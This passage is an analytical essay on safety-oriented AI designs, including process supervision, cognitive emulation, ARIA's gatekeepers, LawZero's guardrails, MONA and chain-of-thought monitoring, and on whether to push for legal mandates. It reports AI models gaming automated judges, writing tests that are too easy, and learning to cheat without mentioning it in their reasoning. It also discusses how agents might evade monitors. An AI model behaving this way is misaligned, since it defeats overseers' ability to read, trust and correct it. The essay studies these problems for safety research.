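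The nonprofit laboratory Ought wanted developers to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. A developer of a travel assistant, for example, would judge whether each step was sound, such as whether the search covered every airline, instead of waiting to score the assistant by whether the traveller arrived on time. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) concedes that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. Ought saw its opportunity in tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over several decades.

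Ought built a research assistant called Elicit on this principle, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate company. Larger developers also took up the idea. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on every step produced better mathematics than feedback on the final answer alone, even when researchers judged only the answers. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried rewarding steps while developing its R1 model and given up, because steps were hard to define and judge, and models learned to exploit the automated judge. DeepSeek instead rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers, and the model reasoned well. However, mathematical answers can be checked quickly and easily, so this result is weak evidence about the slow tasks that Ought had in mind.

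Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, accepted from the start that its designs would be less competitive. Its *Cognitive Emulation* proposes building AI from parts that people understand, so that a chess program, for instance, would play well because it reasoned as a good human player does. Conjecture called this a "slower path" to AGI and compared it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than the later, self-taught AlphaZero. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company added that its systems were meant to be less powerful than superintelligence. It hoped to win customers with software whose reasoning they could read and correct.

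One reader of the first proposal asked whether Conjecture expected lawmakers to ban everything trained end to end. By the end of that year, its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was campaigning with ControlAI for a pause on AGI. Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out further plans for the design in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, but in March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he became ControlAI's US director. The closure is weak evidence against the design, because start-ups fail for many reasons and Conjecture deliberately published few technical details, so outsiders could not test how well the approach worked.

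Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. In 2024, the agency planned to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped the demonstration would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies the AI's output before anyone relies on it.

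The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised AI. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that rapid progress had disproved another assumption, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. In May 2026 Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now builds tools that let many AI agents write and verify secure software.

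LawZero still expects its design to lose little or no capability. In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Scientist AI could reuse today's network architectures and much of the same training data. He thought it might outperform current models, because a system that learns cause and effect should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably invest in a method that gave them better models. Bengio replied that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

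To test whether its method can compete, LawZero plans to use it to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. A tie would support Bengio, although results from small models don't always hold for large ones. The test would also have to include long tasks, because a predictor could match a language model at answering questions and still do worse than an agent at booking trips.

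LawZero's plans have also moved towards the kind of AI that customers want. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) called "non-agentic" the crucial word in the proposal. A year later he was working on an agent built from the same predictor. He believed the agent could have the same kind of guarantees, although LawZero's safety case doesn't yet cover such an agent.

### Seeking a mandate

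A researcher who no longer expects a design to win in the market can ask governments to require it. Leahy has gone furthest, leaving research to campaign. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre wants the US government to pay for research on controllable AI as well as prohibit the uncontrollable kind. The programme, which he compares to Apollo, would fund security mechanisms on chips, provably secure software, and methods for proving that an AI system has features such as an off switch.

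If a law banned the best agents next year and nobody had built a good alternative, companies and their customers would press for its repeal. Public money could prevent this by funding an alternative. Bengio suggests another source of support. He told Wiblin that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia could compete with the leading companies by specialising in safety.

The case for a mandate depends on how much of the competitiveness gap remains after good engineers have tried to close it. If an approval assistant lost only 20 of its 1,000 customers to a trip agent, modest public purchasing might be enough to keep it on sale. If it lost 990, a law would face constant evasion and public opposition. A mandate is most useful between these extremes, where the safer product is good enough for people to accept but not good enough to win in the market. Trials that give people the same model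 with different amounts of autonomy would show where a product falls in this range. Supporters would also need evidence that inspectors can tell the required design from its rivals, because otherwise companies would relabel what they already sell.

### Giving the design a smaller job

A design that can't replace agents may still be able to supervise them. LawZero plans to use its predictor this way first, as a guardrail on other companies' agents. The guardrail doesn't have to plan or carry out the work, so it is at much less of a disadvantage against agents than a complete tool-like product would be.

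Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A guardrail that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of the others would block nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. A person spending two minutes on each could review the blocked actions in under four hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 333 hours. The guardrail preserves nearly all of the agent's speed, but one harmful action a day still gets through.

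This doesn't remove the need to compete. Bengio warned that today's monitors are weak and that very powerful agents will eventually overcome them. A guardrail also has to understand what an agent is doing, whether that is chemistry or network engineering, so it must improve as agents do. According to Wiblin, LawZero would need billions of dollars to train a model at the scale of the leading companies.

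The best evidence for this approach would come from adversarial tests. Researchers could train agents to get harmful actions past a guardrail, then repeat the test with more capable agents and the same guardrail. If detection fell only slowly, a small laboratory could protect people from much larger systems. If detection fell quickly, the guardrail's developer would need nearly as much computing power as the agent's developer.

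Verified designs also have a limited role in regulated industries. A grid operator or a company running clinical trials may need numerical evidence of safety before it can use AI, so an unverified agent can't compete there. Ammann estimates that mature applications of this kind could each bring hundreds of millions of pounds in benefits a year. That would justify the research, but the leading AI companies earn many times as much from their general models, so a few such applications would have little influence on how they build those models.

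Success here could mean that people approve fewer of an AI's actions. Ammann wants AI to work in areas that now require a person's oversight at every step, with proofs replacing much of the checking. People would concentrate on whether the specifications describe what they want. This keeps them in charge of the important decisions only if the specifications include those decisions. For example, a proof that a grid will stay within its voltage limits doesn't show that the choice of whose power to cut first was fair.

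### Keeping the property without the design

Researchers can also abandon a design and look for another way to get the property that made it attractive. Ought wanted systems that gain nothing from gaming their results, and thought such systems would need to be compositional. Some later researchers have tried to train a single agent with the same property. A January 2025 update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision* uses the idea's newer name, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA.

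In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good final result also rewards the earlier steps that led to it. A trip agent could therefore learn to first persuade the traveller to accept a later arrival, because this makes an "on time" score easier to earn. Under MONA, an overseer rewards each step for how useful it looks at the time, and later results don't change that reward. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, since the overseer considers the future, but it gains nothing from a trick the overseer would not approve.

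Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with a model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, but MONA training avoided this. MONA still has a competitiveness gap, because the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. This gap will grow as agents become better than their overseers at planning.

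LawZero is trying something similar by training existing open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. Wiblin reports that this would lose the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves without a collapse in capability. The approach is promising if the property survives further training on long tasks and can be kept with little sacrifice. If the property repeatedly disappears as models improve, researchers should prefer a mandate or a smaller role for the original design.

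### Readable reasoning as a test

Today's agents already write a chain of thought, which is text that a model produces while it works through a problem, and safety researchers would like to keep this property. If a trip agent wrote that it could get a refund by pretending the traveller was ill, a monitor could read this and stop the agent before it contacted the airline.

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that readable reasoning is useful because models learned to reason from human language and, on hard problems, need the text as a kind of working memory. They also asked developers to measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from this text, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train models and which to release.

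They also warned that the property is fragile. If developers reward only correct answers, models may drift into shorthand that people can't follow. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can be worse. OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Ought's approach has this problem too, because supervising the visible process can teach a model to hide how it actually reaches its answers.

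Competition could lead developers to abandon readable reasoning. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model can reason by passing internal numbers from one step to the next instead of words. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 10,000 internal numbers at 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. A model might use very little of that capacity, but even a modest gain in speed or ability would give developers a reason to switch.

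A model's readable text doesn't always fully explain how it reached its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers slipped hints into test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. The questions were simple enough that the model may not have needed to write the hints down. Monitoring is more reliable on tasks that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning, which include many of the most worrying tasks.

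OpenAI has made the clearest promise. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought "as monitorable as possible". This leaves the company to decide how much capability or speed it would give up. That December it published 13 evaluations for measuring monitorability. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes automatic monitoring of written reasoning as a possible defence, but that isn't a promise to keep the reasoning monitorable.

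The law does little so far to keep AI reasoning readable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mentions transparency into chains of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure. The code is voluntary and doesn't require developers to keep reasoning readable. The main tests in the British and American superintelligence bills concern what systems can do and how much control people have over them, so a model could pass or fail whether or not anyone could read its reasoning.

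A rule requiring readable reasoning would be easier to write than a rule favouring tools over agents. Inspectors could check from a model's design whether it carries long reasoning forward in words or in internal numbers. To detect shorthand or concealment, they could make a model misbehave in 200 test cases and count how many a monitor catches. A monitor with a true catch rate of 95% would usually catch between 184 and 196 of them, so the test could distinguish it from one that catches 80%. But developers might train their models to pass, so inspectors would have to keep changing the cases.

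Readable reasoning is a useful test of whether safety properties need legal protection, because keeping it reduces competitiveness much less than giving up agents and helps developers see why a model failed. If leading companies keep it after a faster alternative becomes available, researchers will have more reason to look for properties that companies will adopt voluntarily because they reduce competitiveness only slightly. If companies abandon it, designs that reduce competitiveness far more have little chance of being adopted without a mandate.

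### How to divide the effort

Suppose a researcher has a year to divide between two projects. The *message project* develops ways to check what the parts of a compositional system pass to each other, so it is fully useful only if a mandate keeps such systems in use. The *monitor project* works on any AI system, including end-to-end trained agents. Three quantities affect the choice:

- *p* is the chance that a mandate passes.
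- *e* is the share of advanced systems that obey it.
- *t* is the share of the message project's benefit that carries over to trained agents.

Suppose also that compositional systems are easier to study, so the message project achieves twice as much wherever its results fully apply. Its value relative to the monitor project is then

*w* = 2 × [*pe* + (1 − *pe*) × *t*]

The first month on a project usually achieves more than the tenth. If the benefit of each project grows with the square root of the time spent on it, the best share of the year for the message project is

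*w*² / (1 + *w*²)

With a 20% chance of a mandate, 50% obedience and 30% transfer, *w* is 2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 0.74. The researcher should spend about 35% of the year, or just over four months, on the message project. The last three columns of the table show how this share changes with the amount that transfers.

| Chance of a mandate | Systems that obey it | Nothing transfers | 30% transfers | 60% transfers |
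|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 4% | 35% | 62% |
| 20% | 90% | 11% | 42% | 64% |
| 60% | 50% | 26% | 51% | 67% |
| 60% | 90% | 54% | 65% | 73% |

If nothing transfers, the best share ranges from 4% to 54%, depending almost entirely on politics. If 60% transfers, it ranges only from 62% to 73%. If most of the work will be useful anyway, the researcher doesn't need to predict what Congress will do. Enforcement matters as much as passage, because the formula uses only the product of the two. A 60% chance of a law that half of systems comply with gives the same result as a 30% chance of one that all of them comply with.

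The formula treats every system as equally dangerous, which supporters of a mandate don't believe. Suppose each trained agent is nine times as dangerous as a compositional system, and the researcher wants to reduce total danger. In the bottom row of the table, the expected share of systems obeying the mandate is 54%, but those systems account for only about 12% of the danger. The best share for the message project then falls from 54% to 5% if nothing transfers, and from 65% to 37% if 30% transfers. The safer a mandate makes the systems that obey it, the less of the danger comes from them, and the more valuable it becomes to study the systems that don't obey.

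Researchers can influence how much of their work transfers. A reader of Conjecture's first proposal argued that small organisations contribute most through "transferrable or bolt-on components", and criticised cognitive emulation for being disconnected from other work. A method for checking messages between narrow programs could also help monitor a team of agents that write to one another. ARIA's proof tools can verify software whether a person, a bounded tool or an agent wrote it, so ARIA's new direction makes its research less dependent on a political agreement.

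### When the rule is broken

The main objection to designing for a mandate is that the research may be useless where people most need it. A company that secretly trains a forbidden agent won't divide it into readable parts whose messages can be inspected, and neither will a person who downloads an open-weight model and adds a scaffold. If safety researchers had spent ten years studying only the permitted designs, they would know very little about how to detect or control such agents.

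Supporters can reply that legislators will find it easier to require tool-like AI if a tested design is ready and does most of the same work as the agents they would ban. The research nonprofit Ought similarly expected trouble with early advanced systems to persuade people that it was better to supervise the process an AI follows. It thought people would then switch for the most important uses, but only if researchers had already developed a realistic alternative.

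In the last example, a compositional system has a danger of 1 and a trained agent has a danger of 9. A mandate that 90% of systems obey would lower the average danger from 9 to 1.8, so each extra percentage point in the chance of passing it lowers expected danger by 0.072. If that chance is 60%, making every trained agent 1% safer would lower expected danger by about 0.041. Work on the permitted design would do as much good if it raised the chance of a mandate by about 0.6 percentage points.

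That is a lot to expect of one researcher, but a large laboratory might achieve it with a convincing demonstration. There is little evidence that demonstrations persuade governments. ARIA planned to test almost exactly this theory but abandoned the plan before completing the demonstration, so its experience doesn't show whether a finished system would have changed anyone's mind. AI also advanced faster than the project did, which suggests that a design has to be ready early to have much political effect.

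A working design can also be useful without a mandate, for example as the "reasonable alternative design" in a lawsuit under the AI LEAD Act. It would have to perform nearly as well as the agent, so researchers who hope for a mandate still have good reason to make their designs more competitive.
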